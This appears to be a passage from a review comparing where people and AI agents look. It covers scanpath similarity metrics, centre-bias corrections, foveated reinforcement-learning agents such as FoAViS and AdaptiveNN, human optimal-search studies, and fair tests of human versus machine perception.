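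- **Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS)** rescales the map so that its average height is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. It is then the average height at the places where the second observer looked. A score of 0 is chance, and 1 means that those places were one standard deviation above average.
- **AUC**, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the map is higher at a place where the second observer looked than at one where they did not. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

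Both scores reward looking at generally popular places. *Saliency Prediction with External Knowledge* (2020) describes a variant, shuffled AUC, that compares the places people fixated in one image with the places they looked at in other images. The paper uses it because human fixations cluster near the centre of pictures. A map that always predicts the centre scores at chance on shuffled AUC, according to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016).

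Maps also combine looks from different moments. For the thesis *Active Visual Search*, Wu (2024) recorded people as they walked among tables and cages in search of an object. In each room layout, people preferred to stand in three or four places. These places changed between the beginning, middle and end of a trial, which a single map for the whole trial would hide. Wu also compared the recordings with a mathematical model of an ideal searcher, which chose generally sensible places to look, but in a different order from people.

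### The order of looks

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two scanpaths by matching each fixation in one to at least one fixation in the other. The matches must keep the original order, but one fixation may match several in a row, as if time were stretched. The score is the smallest total distance between matched fixations, so lower is closer. If d(aᵢ, bⱼ) is the distance between fixation i of the first scanpath and fixation j of the second, a program builds up the total step by step:

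D(i, j) = d(aᵢ, bⱼ) + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

Stretching makes sense when one observer is just slower, but in the block task it would hide the agents' habit of requesting the same view repeatedly. Suppose a person looks once at the left object and once at the right, while an agent requests the same left view five times before the same right view. Stretching matches all five requests to the person's first look, so the distance is zero.

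ScanMatch compares two scanpaths by turning each into a string of letters. It divides the picture into cells, gives each cell a letter and aligns the two strings, with credit for identical or nearby cells and a penalty for gaps. It can also account for how long each fixation lasts. Identical scanpaths score 1. If researchers applied it to the block task, an agent's five looks would leave at least 87 of a person's 92 fixations unmatched, so the score would mostly reflect the difference in the number of looks.

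Shuffling a sequence of fixations can isolate the effect of their order. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares people's first five fixations with five points chosen by a model. The researchers scored how similar the model's sequence was to people's, then shuffled it five times and subtracted the average score of the shuffled versions. Shuffling keeps the places the same, so any remaining similarity must come from the order.

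Scanpaths also differ between people, so all these measures need a human-to-human score for reference. *Scanpath Prediction on Information Visualisations* (2021) takes this reference from the scores between real viewers of the same image. *Learned but Not Read* (2026) leaves out one person at a time and scores that person with the same program that scores the model.

Researchers also have to decide which people to compare a model with. *Behind the Machine's Gaze* (2022) reports both the average similarity to all viewers and the similarity to the closest one. A model that follows one person's strategy gets a lower average if others view the image differently. It still scores well on the closest match, but a close match is also more likely to occur by chance when there are more viewers.

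The block experiment provides few suitable pairs of people. About 16 trials share the same complexity, orientation, starting position and correct answer. If the experimenters spread the objects evenly over these trials, only about four people saw any given pair of identical objects under the same conditions, and only one or two saw any given pair of different objects.

A model can exceed even the human-to-human score. Kümmerer and Bethge (2021), in *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction*, simulated observers who usually looked at four objects in a fixed order but sometimes jumped to a random one. Of the several models they compared with these scanpaths, one that never jumped scored 7% to 8% higher on ScanMatch and MultiMatch, a related measure, than the process that had generated the data. One observer's random jumps rarely coincide with another's, so leaving them out improves the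 average match. An agent that relies on a few views could benefit in the same way, because where it looks is unusually predictable.

Kümmerer and Bethge recommend predicting one fixation at a time instead. The model receives a person's fixations so far and assigns a probability to each possible next one. It scores higher when it gives more probability to the fixation the person actually makes, and on average no wrong model can score higher than the true one. Because each prediction starts from the person's own fixations, an early mismatch does not carry over into later predictions.

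Solbach and Tsotsos could apply this method to the human trials they have already converted to the agents' grid. With 12 positions, an agent chooses among 24 views and two answers. A policy that gave all 26 options equal probability would need log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, to encode each human choice. If a trained agent's policy needed fewer bits, the agent would have learned something about where people look. If it needed more, it would predict people's choices worse than random choice does.

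### When looking at the centre scores well

A policy can score well on these measures just by looking near the middle of every picture, because people tend to look there whatever the picture shows. Photographers put interesting things in the middle, viewers learn to expect them there, and it is a convenient resting place for the eyes. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) measured how much this centre bias can inflate an agent's score in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*.

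Gaze-CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of single objects and the eye movements of people identifying them. For 9,116 test pictures from this set, the human scanpaths, each 12 fixations long, were compared with three references: the same human scanpath, a scanpath that stayed at the centre for all 12 fixations, and one that stayed in a corner.

| Reference | DTW (lower is closer) | ScanMatch | NSS | AUC |
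|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same human scanpath | 0.003 | 1.000 | 6.052 | 0.995 |
| Always the centre | 702.24 | 0.300 | 1.145 | 0.652 |
| Always a corner | 2,023.87 | 0.013 | −0.053 | 0.541 |

To correct for the bias, Pan and colleagues first place each score on a scale from the corner (0) to the human reference (1). For DTW, the centre policy gets

(2,023.87 − 702.24) / (2,023.87 − 0.003) ≈ 0.65

A policy that never moves its gaze therefore covers about 65% of the distance from the corner to the human reference on this measure, and 20% to 29% on the other three.

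Pan and colleagues then subtract the centre policy's result from the agent's, so the agent gets credit only for doing better than the centre. They average the four differences and add a small bonus for human-like movement:

GCS = average corrected score + 0.1 × movement similarity

GCS stands for Gaze Consistency Score. Movement similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1, compares six properties of the scanpaths, including their total length, how much of the picture they cover and how varied their directions are.

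The agents were image classifiers that saw only part of a picture at each of 12 steps. They had a memory and learned where to look by reinforcement learning, with correct classification as the goal. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the sharp patch at the point of gaze and the amount of blurred surroundings the agent could see, which gave 36 settings. These three stand out:

| Setting | Accuracy | DTW | NSS | AUC | GCS | Path length (pixels) |
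|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest GCS | 58.5% | 835.5 | 0.401 | 0.681 | 0.029 | 190.5 |
| Highest accuracy | 65.3% | 986.9 | 0.427 | 0.669 | 0.006 | 329.8 |
| Best DTW | 56.5% | 783.6 | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.011 | 123.7 |

Accuracy was only modestly related to GCS across the settings, and the most accurate agent was not the most human-like one. Even the most human-like agent was not very close to people, whose scanpaths averaged 429.9 pixels, more than twice the length of the agent's.

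No agent beat the centre policy on DTW, and the most human-like agent was also far behind it on NSS. That agent's corrected scores, calculated from the published averages, are −0.07 for DTW, −0.12 for NSS and +0.07 for AUC. Unless it did much better than the centre policy on ScanMatch, its four scores average below zero and its positive GCS comes entirely from the movement bonus. Pan and colleagues report that reweighting or removing the bonus does not change the overall pattern across settings. This supports their comparison between settings, but not a claim that the best agent follows human scanpaths more closely than a motionless gaze does.

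The human reference is also too strict, because it compares each scanpath with itself. Two people looking at the same picture would not get a DTW of 0.003. If they typically got 500, for example, the centre policy would cover 87% of the distance to the human level, not 65%. Pan and colleagues also trained most settings from a single random start, so a difference of 0.02 in GCS may not appear again if the training is repeated. GCS is also the main measure of human likeness in *EVA* (2026), which describes another classifier that moves its gaze.

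The block task needs a similar baseline. The simulation aims the camera at an object automatically, so even an agent that chooses at random always looks where people look. The baseline might be a policy that stays at the person's starting position and alternates between the two objects. An agent's heat map would be evidence of a human-like strategy only if it matched the human map better than the baseline's did.

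### Human and agent attention in Atari games

An earlier comparison used agents that could not move their gaze. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained agents with PPO on six Atari video games. The agents received the whole screen, so to find out which parts influenced them, the researchers blurred one small region at a time and measured how much the activity in the network's last layer changed. A large change meant the region influenced the agent.

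The human data came from recording skilled players' eye movements as they played slowed-down versions of the games. Agents often reached situations that these players had avoided, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to predict where people would look. They then compared the human and agent maps on 100 screens from each game.

The average correlation between the maps was 0.170 before training and 0.320 afterwards. The maps of agents trained from different random starts were much more similar to each other, with a correlation of 0.924. The paper gives no correlation between individual players, but the predictions of the human gaze network had a correlation of only 0.562 with the players' actual gaze, so 1 is not a realistic target.

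Agents' scores and their similarity to people both rose during training, with an average correlation of 0.813. Almost anything that improves during training would correlate with the score, so this correlation does not show that looking at the right places caused the better scores.

An agent can have a human-like map and still make a poor decision. On screens recorded just before an agent lost a life, the maps were more human-like than usual in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Seaquest*. The Pac-Man agent responded to the ghost but still ran into it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the maps at these moments were less human-like than usual, and in one example the agent overlooked an enemy that a person would have watched.

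Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor and found that agents' maps were most human-like at 0.9. At 0.9999, agents playing *Breakout* responded mainly to the display of remaining lives, which people rarely look at. Solbach and Tsotsos used only 0.99 in the block task, so the effect of the discount factor on their agents' viewpoints is unknown.

Later work has compared people and agents more directly. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained networks to predict a player's next action from as little of the screen as possible. Predicting people's actions required less of the screen than predicting agents' actions. In the block task, agents used fewer views than people did, so a narrow focus is not a general trait of trained agents. An Atari agent receives the whole screen without losing reward,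 whereas each look in the block task reduces the discounted reward.

Krauss and Yairi also checked for centre bias by comparing each type of map with predicted human gaze, on a scale where a random map scores 1. The maps for human actions scored 3.75, those for agents 3.25 and a simple map of the centre 2.92. With only six games, the score for human actions was not statistically significantly different from either of the other two. In the driving game *Enduro*, the centre map clearly scored highest.

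*CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) describes an Atari agent that controls where it looks. The agent sees one region of the screen at a time, remembers the last four and loses reward for large eye movements. Early in a game, its overall map of looks was close to the human one, but its scanpaths (the order of those looks) were not. In one scene from *Asterix*, the agent kept looking at an empty area at the middle right of the screen while its character was in the top left corner. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that maps alone are not enough to evaluate how an observer samples a scene.

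### Testing whether a strategy matters

All these measures describe how an observer looks at a scene, but not whether its looking affects its answers. An agent might do equally well without the viewpoint it visits most. Guo and colleagues recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses, then changing the scene to test them. In the block task, researchers could also change the observer's viewpoints, but Solbach and Tsotsos report no such test.

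Researchers could begin by blocking the position that the best agent chose in 44.5% of its decisions. They would set the probability of that choice to zero and scale up the others. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the agent did not need that position. If accuracy fell, they would have to check whether the disruption alone was the cause, for example by blocking another position the agent often chose.

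Retraining the agent without the position would test something different, because a trained agent may depend on a view that the task does not require, and a retrained one would then learn to use another. People could do the same test with a barrier across the part of the room they use most. They would probably walk elsewhere and remain accurate, which would show flexibility that a heat map cannot measure.

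In a related test on Atari games, Krauss and Yairi trained some agents on only the parts of the screen that best predicted human actions, about 16% of the information, and others on the rest. The first group did about as well as agents that saw the whole screen and significantly better than the second group, which had far more information. The selected parts are therefore especially useful for learning the games. But both groups had restricted views from the start of training, so the test does not show which parts an agent trained on the whole screen relies on.

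A second kind of intervention shows one observer what another chose to look at. Hassler and colleagues did this with two versions of their image-viewing system, giving one the fixations that the other had learned to make. In the block task, experimenters could show people the few images that an agent requested and ask for an answer. If people do well, the images contain enough information for a general comparison of the objects. If they do badly where the agent succeeded, the agent has probably memorised which answer goes with which image.

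The reverse test, which gives an agent a person's sequence of views, is harder to interpret. The agent might fail because it has no memory, or because it never practised on those images. Giving it another successful agent's views would help to separate these explanations. If it could use that agent's views but not the person's, unfamiliar images alone would be an unlikely cause.

Researchers can also change the cost of a look. Suppose each look costs a fixed amount c and there is no discount. With accuracy p and n looks, the expected return is

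R = 2p − 1 − cn

Another look is then worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than c/2, which is one percentage point when c = 0.02. As c rises, an agent that chooses its looks for the information they provide should drop the least useful ones first, and its accuracy should fall slowly. An agent that repeats looks because it cannot remember them might drop only the repeats and lose no accuracy.

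The agent would need retraining for each penalty, because a trained policy does not change when the reward does. An experimenter could tell people the new rule, such as a small deduction from their payment for every second they take. Pelz found that people doing the block-copying task look back less often when each look takes more effort. If people could answer almost as accurately with 20 fixations as with 92, much of the difference in the number of looks would reflect the instruction to be careful and how easy it is to look, rather than a need for more information.

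## How limits on what an agent sees change where it looks

The agents in the block task received every part of an image in equal detail, so pointing the camera straight at an object already in the frame adds little. Moving the camera to a new position can still reveal a hidden block, but turning it in place only brings in what was outside the frame.

Human vision has foveation, which means that it is sharp at the point of gaze and becomes coarser with distance from it. Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*, describe the fall in resolution with a simple formula. At θ degrees from the point of gaze, the resolution relative to the centre is

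R(θ) = α / (α + θ)

where a smaller α means a steeper fall. With α = 0.63, the value they fitted to people, resolution drops to 50% at 0.63°, 11% at 5° and 6% at 10°. With α = 20, it is still 67% at 10°. A foveated observer gets fine detail from only one small region per fixation, and has to choose the next region from a blurred view of it.

A fovea can also emerge through learning. Hassler and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Brian Cheung and colleagues let a network learn to spread a limited number of sampling points over an image. The network learned to place the points densely in the centre and sparsely around it, provided it could shift its gaze but not zoom.

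### Testing an agent's eyesight

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind gave a trained agent some of the eye tests that psychologists give people (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018, *Psychlab*). The agent stood before a simulated monitor in a 3D game world and answered by turning its gaze towards an item on the screen. The agent, UNREAL, had a convolutional network, a recurrent memory and an input of 84 × 84 pixels. The human results come from one person, who co-wrote the paper, so they cannot show how much people vary.

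In the acuity test, the observer reports which way the gap in a C-shaped ring points, and the ring shrinks as the answers improve. The UNREAL agent did worse than the person even when the person saw the same 84 × 84 pixels. Its input was equally sharp everywhere, but the network did not use all the detail. Leibo and colleagues suspect that the network loses some of it when shrinking the image between layers.

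Visual search produced a clearer difference in strategy, although both the person and UNREAL were almost perfectly accurate. The person's response time did not depend on the number of items when the target differed from all the others in colour alone or in orientation alone, but it rose linearly with that number when only the combination of colour and orientation identified the target. UNREAL's response time stayed flat in all three searches. Leibo and colleagues had expected this because a convolutional network applies the same filters to the whole image at once, so the agent did not need to go through the items in turn.

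Another Psychlab test resembles the same-different task. The observer sees a set of objects, waits, sees a second set and decides whether anything has changed. UNREAL had a memory but performed at chance, even with the shortest delays and the fewest objects. So giving the block-task agents a recurrent memory might not be enough to make them use it as people do.

Leibo and colleagues added the fovea after finding that UNREAL learned to point at large targets faster than at small ones. They think this is because a convolutional network adds up its learning signal over the image, so a larger object causes a larger update. When a large item worth one point appeared beside a small one worth two, the agent tended to settle on the large one.

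Leibo and colleagues reasoned that enlarging the centre of the image should help when the important object is usually there. They rendered the game at 168 × 168 pixels and kept 84 rows and 84 columns, closely spaced in the middle and further apart towards the edges. With this input, the UNREAL agent scored higher on all eight "laser tag" games, in which players aim at one another. The network received the same number of pixels as before, so the gain came from concentrating them at the centre. The researchers report scores but not where the agent looked, so the experiment does not show whether enlarging the centre changed its gaze.

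### An agent that looks in order to describe

People who view a picture without instructions tend to look near the centre first, then at people, text and objects that someone in the picture is looking at or holding. Murlidaran and colleagues asked whether these habits could arise in an agent with human-like foveation whose task is to understand the scene. They did not train the agent on human gaze.

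The agent works with a vision-language model, which receives a picture that is sharp only where the agent has looked and describes it in one sentence. A program measures how similar this sentence is in meaning to the model's description of the fully sharp picture. If S(j) is the similarity after look j, the reward for that look is

r(j) = S(j) − max[S(0), …, S(j − 1)]

scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with negative values set to 0. A look therefore earns something only if it brings the description closer to the full one than any earlier look did. Places stay sharp once the agent has looked at them, which amounts to a perfect memory for detail.

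To set the foveation, the researchers had 20 people describe pictures after two or four fixations. They gave the model the same fixations and adjusted α until its descriptions were about as accurate as the people's. The fitted α reflects how much blur harms understanding and is not a direct measurement of the eye.

The trained agent then looked four times at each of 147 new images, and the researchers compared these looks with the first four fixations of 50 other people. The agent looked at text and at objects relevant to the scene about as often as people did. It looked more often at objects that someone was holding or looking at than at other objects, and its first look tended to land near the centre. Both the agent and the people started from a point about 10° below the centre, so they had to move their gaze to get there.

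Murlidaran and colleagues also trained agents with the same foveation on two other tasks, and tested existing models that predict where people look. The table gives two measures of how well each agent's and model's map matched human fixations.

| Model | Purpose | AUC | Correlation with human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene-description agent | Describe the scene | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Classification agent | Choose a category for the scene | 0.871 | 0.28 |
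| Search agent | Describe the smallest man-made object | 0.809 | 0.18 |
| DeepGaze | Predict human fixations, after training on them | 0.931 | 0.63 |
| GBVS | Find visually conspicuous regions | 0.845 | 0.24 |
| Itti-Koch | Find visually conspicuous regions | 0.533 | 0.06 |

DeepGaze was the best at predicting exactly where people look, as expected of a model trained on human gaze. But it overestimated how often viewers look at people, text and relevant objects, and the scene-description agent predicted those frequencies more accurately. Murlidaran and colleagues point out that DeepGaze was trained on three to five seconds of viewing, whereas their comparison covers only the first four fixations.

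Two features of the comparison favour the scene-description agent. An object counted as relevant if deleting it changed a model's description of the scene, which is close to what the agent was rewarded for. People also looked at these objects more than at irrelevant ones, though, so the category is related to human gaze too. The scene-description agent's results are averages over five training runs, while each agent with another task had only one, so part of the gap between tasks could be due to chance.

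Making foveation weaker or stronger than in humans made the match worse. With α = 20, about 32 times the human value, almost the whole picture is fairly sharp from the start. With α = 0.2, about a third of the human value, resolution at 5° is only 4%. Both versions looked at text and objects less often than people did. With weak foveation, this is probably because the first description is already good, so later looks add little reward for training to reinforce. With very strong foveation, the agent may be unable to tell where the text is. The researchers tried only these two extremes, so the results do not show how closely foveation has to match the human value.

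Weak foveation also reduced the agent's preference for the centre. Murlidaran and colleagues conclude that centre bias does not come only from how photographers compose pictures. No part of the picture is very far from the centre, so the centre is a good place to start looking. If they are right, a correction for centre bias like that of Pan and colleagues may remove some real similarity in strategy as well as spurious similarity.

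Another version of the agent, without access to the correct description, earned reward when a look made the vision-language model less uncertain about its next words. This version matched human frequencies at least as well.

The scene-description agent looked at people less often than humans did, both in these images and in a set of 40 that 6,720 people had viewed. It also mostly looked at people's bodies, while humans looked at their faces. When the researchers asked for descriptions that included each person's feelings and gender, the agent looked at people more, but it still looked at faces less often than humans do. The researchers suspect that their small vision-language model is poor at reading faces. Another possible reason is that their blur omits crowding, which makes neighbouring features hard to tell apart in peripheral vision. Humans may also look at faces for reasons that have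 little to do with describing the scene.

### Learning what to see and where to look together

Murlidaran and colleagues left the vision-language model unchanged and trained only the part that chose where to look. Hassler and colleagues' system, FoAViS, learns to recognise things while it learns where to look.

Each look takes 4,096 samples of the image, arranged in 64 rings of 64 points. The rings are close together near the point of gaze and farther apart away from it. A network turns the samples into features and adds them to a memory laid out as a 64 × 64 map of the image. From this map, the policy gives each cell a probability of being the next place to look. The reward for a look is how much it reduces the error of the system's answer, with no credit for what later looks reveal.

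Hassler and colleagues trained one version to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, using four looks that always began at the centre. They trained another version on random looks, then tested both with looks from several sources:

| Source of the looks | Accuracy of the system trained with its own policy | Accuracy of the system trained on random looks |
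|---|---|---|
| First look only | 58.8% | 59.0% |
| Random | 63.3% | 63.7% |
| Fixed triangle pattern | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Policy learned for labelling the parts of indoor and outdoor scenes | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| Policy learned for ImageNet | 68.5% | 66.3% |

After a first look, three random looks raised the accuracy of the system trained to choose its own looks by 4.5 percentage points, while three looks it chose raised it by 9.7. Unfamiliarity with random looks probably explains little of this difference, because a system trained on random looks did hardly any better with them. The chosen looks were more informative than the random ones. The system had also adapted to its own way of looking, since the looks it chose helped the system trained on random looks less.

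Looks that a policy had learned for a different task were barely more useful than looks in a fixed triangle. Like the results of Murlidaran and colleagues, this suggests that an agent's gaze depends on its task as well as its fovea.

A comparable network that received the whole image at once, with as many pixels as FoAViS gets in four looks, reached 70.5%. Foveation made the choice of where to look matter, but it did not make FoAViS better at classifying these small images.

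### Where FoAViS and people differ

Hassler and colleagues compared the system's scanpaths with recordings of people viewing photographs. The system and the people both shifted their gaze horizontally or vertically more often than diagonally. The system's preference appears to come from the photographs, which often contain upright objects and things side by side. A version that searched for a digit among randomly scattered letters had no such preference. For people, diagonal eye movements also take more effort.

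Like people, FoAViS avoided recently viewed places only temporarily. The policy's score for a place rose until the system looked there, dropped sharply and then partly recovered. But the system's gaze shifts were longer than people's. People also tend to make a long shift to a new part of the scene and then explore it with short ones, a pattern FoAViS showed no more than random looks would.

Long gaze shifts have drawbacks for people that they do not have for FoAViS. People see poorly during these shifts, which take longer and land less accurately than short ones, and very long shifts require turning the head. Since FoAViS is foveated but still makes long shifts, Hassler and colleagues suggest that foveation alone may not account for people's short ones. They treat the comparison as a first reference point because their system works in pixels, which have no fixed relation to degrees of human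 vision.

Agents trained on the same task learned to look in different places, even when they differed only in their random starting weights. Given the same earlier looks, they chose next looks that were on average at least 20% of the image's width apart. A comparison between people and a single trained agent may therefore depend partly on which agent the training produced.

### A cheaper way to see a large scene

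AdaptiveNN, described in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025), has a cruder limit on its vision. It begins with a small, coarse copy of the whole image, then examines square patches in full detail, one at a time. Each patch is equally sharp throughout, whereas human vision gets less sharp away from the point of gaze. A second network estimates how much the system would gain by looking further, and the system stops when the estimate falls below a threshold.

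AdaptiveNN was designed to save computation by choosing where to look, which saves the most when the relevant part of a scene is small. On ImageNet, it matched ordinary networks with between a fifth and a quarter of the computation. On large photographs taken from moving cars, in which it had to recognise small traffic signs, it needed only about one twenty-eighth.

Wang and colleagues then compared the system with people in three ways. The first used SALICON, a collection of images that had each been explored for five seconds by about 60 people. On a scale where random looks score 0 and one person's looks score 1 on average, AdaptiveNN scored above 1. Fixed rules and maps of the regions that influence an ordinary classifier scored between −0.1 and 0.4.

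An observer that looks only where most people look can score higher than a real person, so a score above 1 does not mean AdaptiveNN's gaze is more human than a person's. Also, SALICON's participants explored the images by moving a mouse, so the data may not match eye movements exactly.

In the second comparison, ten people rated how hard various ImageNet pictures were to classify. The pictures they rated harder on average tended to be those where the system estimated it would gain more by looking further, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.80 in six categories of picture.

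The third comparison was a "visual Turing test". The 39 judges saw two examples of behaviour, such as two sets of looks at an image, and tried to pick the one that came from a machine. They were right 50% to 51% of the time when the machine was AdaptiveNN, and at least 80% of the time when the looks or difficulty scores were random. This shows that the system avoids obvious mistakes, but people may not be good at judging scanpaths. They might miss a difference in the length of gaze shifts that a measurement like Hassler and colleagues' would reveal.

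AdaptiveNN's square patches are not much like a human fovea, yet it looked at many of the same places as people, including faces and hands. Some limit on the detail an agent sees may be enough to make it look where people often look. Matching how often people look at each kind of thing, or how far they move their gaze, seems to require more than such a limit.

### Do people look in the best places?

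Training encourages an agent to look where people look only if people are good at choosing where to look. Vision scientists disagree about whether they are.

In 2005, Jiri Najemnik and Wilson Geisler described an ideal searcher looking for a small target in visual noise. This model uses how visible the target is at each distance from the point of gaze, and updates the probability that the target is at each location. It sometimes looks at a point between several candidate locations, where it can check all of them at once, instead of at the most likely one. People needed about as many fixations as the model to find the target, which suggested that they also look where they will learn the most.

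The number of fixations is weak evidence for a strategy, though. *Inefficient Eye Movements* describes a simpler alternative by Alasdair Clarke and colleagues, a model that draws each eye movement at random from a collection of movements. This model can also account for human search performance, without calculating what a look will reveal.

Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, tested the choice itself. Observers saw three squares in a row and could move their eyes to only one of them. A small dot then appeared near the top or bottom of the left or right square, never the middle one, and the observer had to say which. Let ψ(x) be the probability of a correct answer when the dot's square is x degrees from the point of gaze, and d the distance between neighbouring squares. The two options give

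P(middle) = ψ(d)

P(side) = ½[ψ(0) + ψ(2d)]

Suppose an observer is always right at the point of gaze. If the squares are close together, accuracy might be ψ(d) = 0.95 at distance d from gaze and ψ(2d) = 0.70 at twice that distance. Looking at the middle then gives 95% accuracy, and looking at a side gives 85%. If the squares are far apart, the values might be 0.60 and 0.50, so looking at the middle gives 60% and looking at a side gives 75%. To maximize accuracy, the observer should switch from the middle to a side at some critical distance.

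Morvan and Maloney measured each observer's ψ, calculated the critical distance and paid observers for correct answers. No observer changed strategy as the distance changed, or as the size of the squares changed in a second experiment. On average, observers chose the better option only 57% of the time. By telling observers where to look, the researchers confirmed that the better option would have earned them more.

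Morvan and Maloney tested only a handful of people and deliberately gave them little chance to learn by trial and error. They mixed the distances at random because, according to the theory they were testing, people already take their own eyesight into account. A reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, gets a lot of rewarded practice. When AdaptiveNN searched for digits scattered over a black background, it learned something similar to the middle strategy, covering two neighbouring targets with one look.

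In 2017, Nowakowska, Clarke and Hunt found another kind of inefficiency when they asked people whether a line with a certain tilt was present in a display. On one half of the display, the other lines had similar orientations, so people could see a target there with their peripheral vision. On the other half, the orientations varied and people had to look directly, so the best strategy was to look only at that half. Most participants looked at the easy half too often, and *Does precrastination explain why some observers are suboptimal* cites an estimate that each such fixation slowed them by 360 milliseconds. Some participants came close to the best strategy, some looked at random and some did worse than random.

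The same people might search well in another display. *Search strategies vary between different types of stimuli* (Nowakowska, Clarke and colleagues, 2019) replaced the lines with computer icons, using identical folders on the easy half. All participants searched efficiently, even when the icons were unrecognisable or had no colour. Search became less efficient again with polygons.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about the observer. *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* reports that an ideal-searcher model predicts human eye movements better with limits on memory and on the length and accuracy of gaze shifts. FoAViS lacks two of these limits, which may help explain why its gaze shifts are longer.

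In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) found that people who searched a brief display without moving their eyes did slightly better than the optimum calculated for independent information from each location. Simple fixed rules also came close to that optimum, so good performance does not prove that people carry out the ideal searcher's calculation.

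An agent whose gaze differs from people's may be looking in worse places or better ones. For example, an agent that ignored the easy half of Nowakowska and colleagues' display would score poorly on similarity to the average participant but would find the target sooner. To tell whether a difference helps or hurts, researchers need to compare how quickly and accurately agents and people answer under the same limits, as well as where they look. Training a foveated agent on the split display would be a simple test because the best strategy is known.

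### From pictures to solid objects

None of these experiments lets the observer walk around an object. The agents examined flat images or a simulated screen, or moved through a game. *A Resource-Rational Account of Human Eye Movements During Immersive Visual Search* comes somewhat closer. Its participants looked for objects in virtual rooms and could move their eyes and head freely, but they saw each room from a fixed viewpoint.

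With a solid object, the observer has to choose a viewpoint as well as a direction of gaze. Memory also becomes harder, because FoAViS stores what it sees by its position in the image, and that position changes whenever the observer takes a step.

Foveation would probably still change how an agent approaches the block task. From one of the starting positions, the two objects are 40° apart. If Murlidaran and colleagues' formula holds that far from the point of gaze, an agent looking straight at one object would see the other at about 1.6% of full resolution, and its bars, about 0.7° wide from there, would blur together. The agent could then no longer compare details of both objects in a single image and, like people, would have to look back and forth and rely on memory.

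## What a human benchmark says about machine perception

If a foveated agent did learn to look back and forth between the two block objects, its accuracy alone would not show this. A human-level score can support three claims: that the machine does this task as well as people, that it would still do so if the conditions changed, and that it reaches its answers the way people do.

To show that a machine is as accurate as people, researchers have to give both the same trials and the same information. To show that it would stay accurate under new conditions, they have to change something that shouldn't matter to an observer who understands the task, such as the colour of the objects or the position of the camera. To show that it uses a human-like method, they need records of how each observer looks at the scene, which trials it gets wrong and what happens when an experimenter removes a cue.

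A machine could keep giving correct answers in hundreds of new settings by a method no person uses, and a machine that works much as people do could still score badly. Solbach and Tsotsos's agents had a simplified set-up, so their results do not fully establish even that the agents are as accurate as people.

### Performance and competence

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They have some grasp of falling objects but too little control of their hands to show it.

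A better test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but that might be only because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone recommends the same care with machines. Researchers can give a machine a human limitation, as Elsayed and colleagues did by putting a model of the human retina in front of several networks. They then searched for small changes to an image that would make the networks misclassify it. People usually can't see the changes in such adversarial images, so the errors look bizarre. But to make these networks label a cat as a dog, the researchers had to add features that looked dog-like to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

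Researchers can also impose a machine's limitation on people. Some networks label certain striped patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone placed a similar restriction on people, their choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict.

Firestone also applies the argument to reinforcement learning. Programs that beat the best video game players often use strategies that experts find strange, but they may also see the whole map and react faster than any person. If they had the same limits as people, they might play more like them. The block-task agents had similar advantages, such as being able to jump across the room.

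### Two conclusions that a fairer test reversed

When researchers cannot give people and machines the same limits, Firestone suggests adapting the task to each. His example comes from *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020), which re-examined a reported difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. Between the smallest picture people could recognise and a slightly smaller one, their success rate fell by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This drop, called the recognition gap, was only 0.14 for machines. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the machines lacked.

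But the experimenters had chosen those crops by testing people. Funke and colleagues instead used a network to select the crops, repeatedly keeping the one it classified best until its confidence in the correct answer fell below 0.5. The network's gap was then 0.99. This figure is based on a single network's confidence and the human figure on a proportion of people, so they measure slightly different things. Still, the network was clearly sensitive to small losses of information, and it differed from people in which details it relied on.

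The other reversal concerns same-different tasks, which Firestone treated as a case where a difference between people and machines survives a fair test. Kim, Ricci and Serre had trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings, and all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The best network failed to learn one problem from a million examples, though people understand it after six.

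The networks in the earlier study had at most six layers and no feedback connections, and the study suggested that feedback was probably important for same-different judgements. Funke and colleagues used ResNet-50, a much deeper network already trained to classify photographs, and trained it further on 28,000 examples of each problem. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems, including the same-different ones. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections either, so feedback cannot be necessary for these problems.

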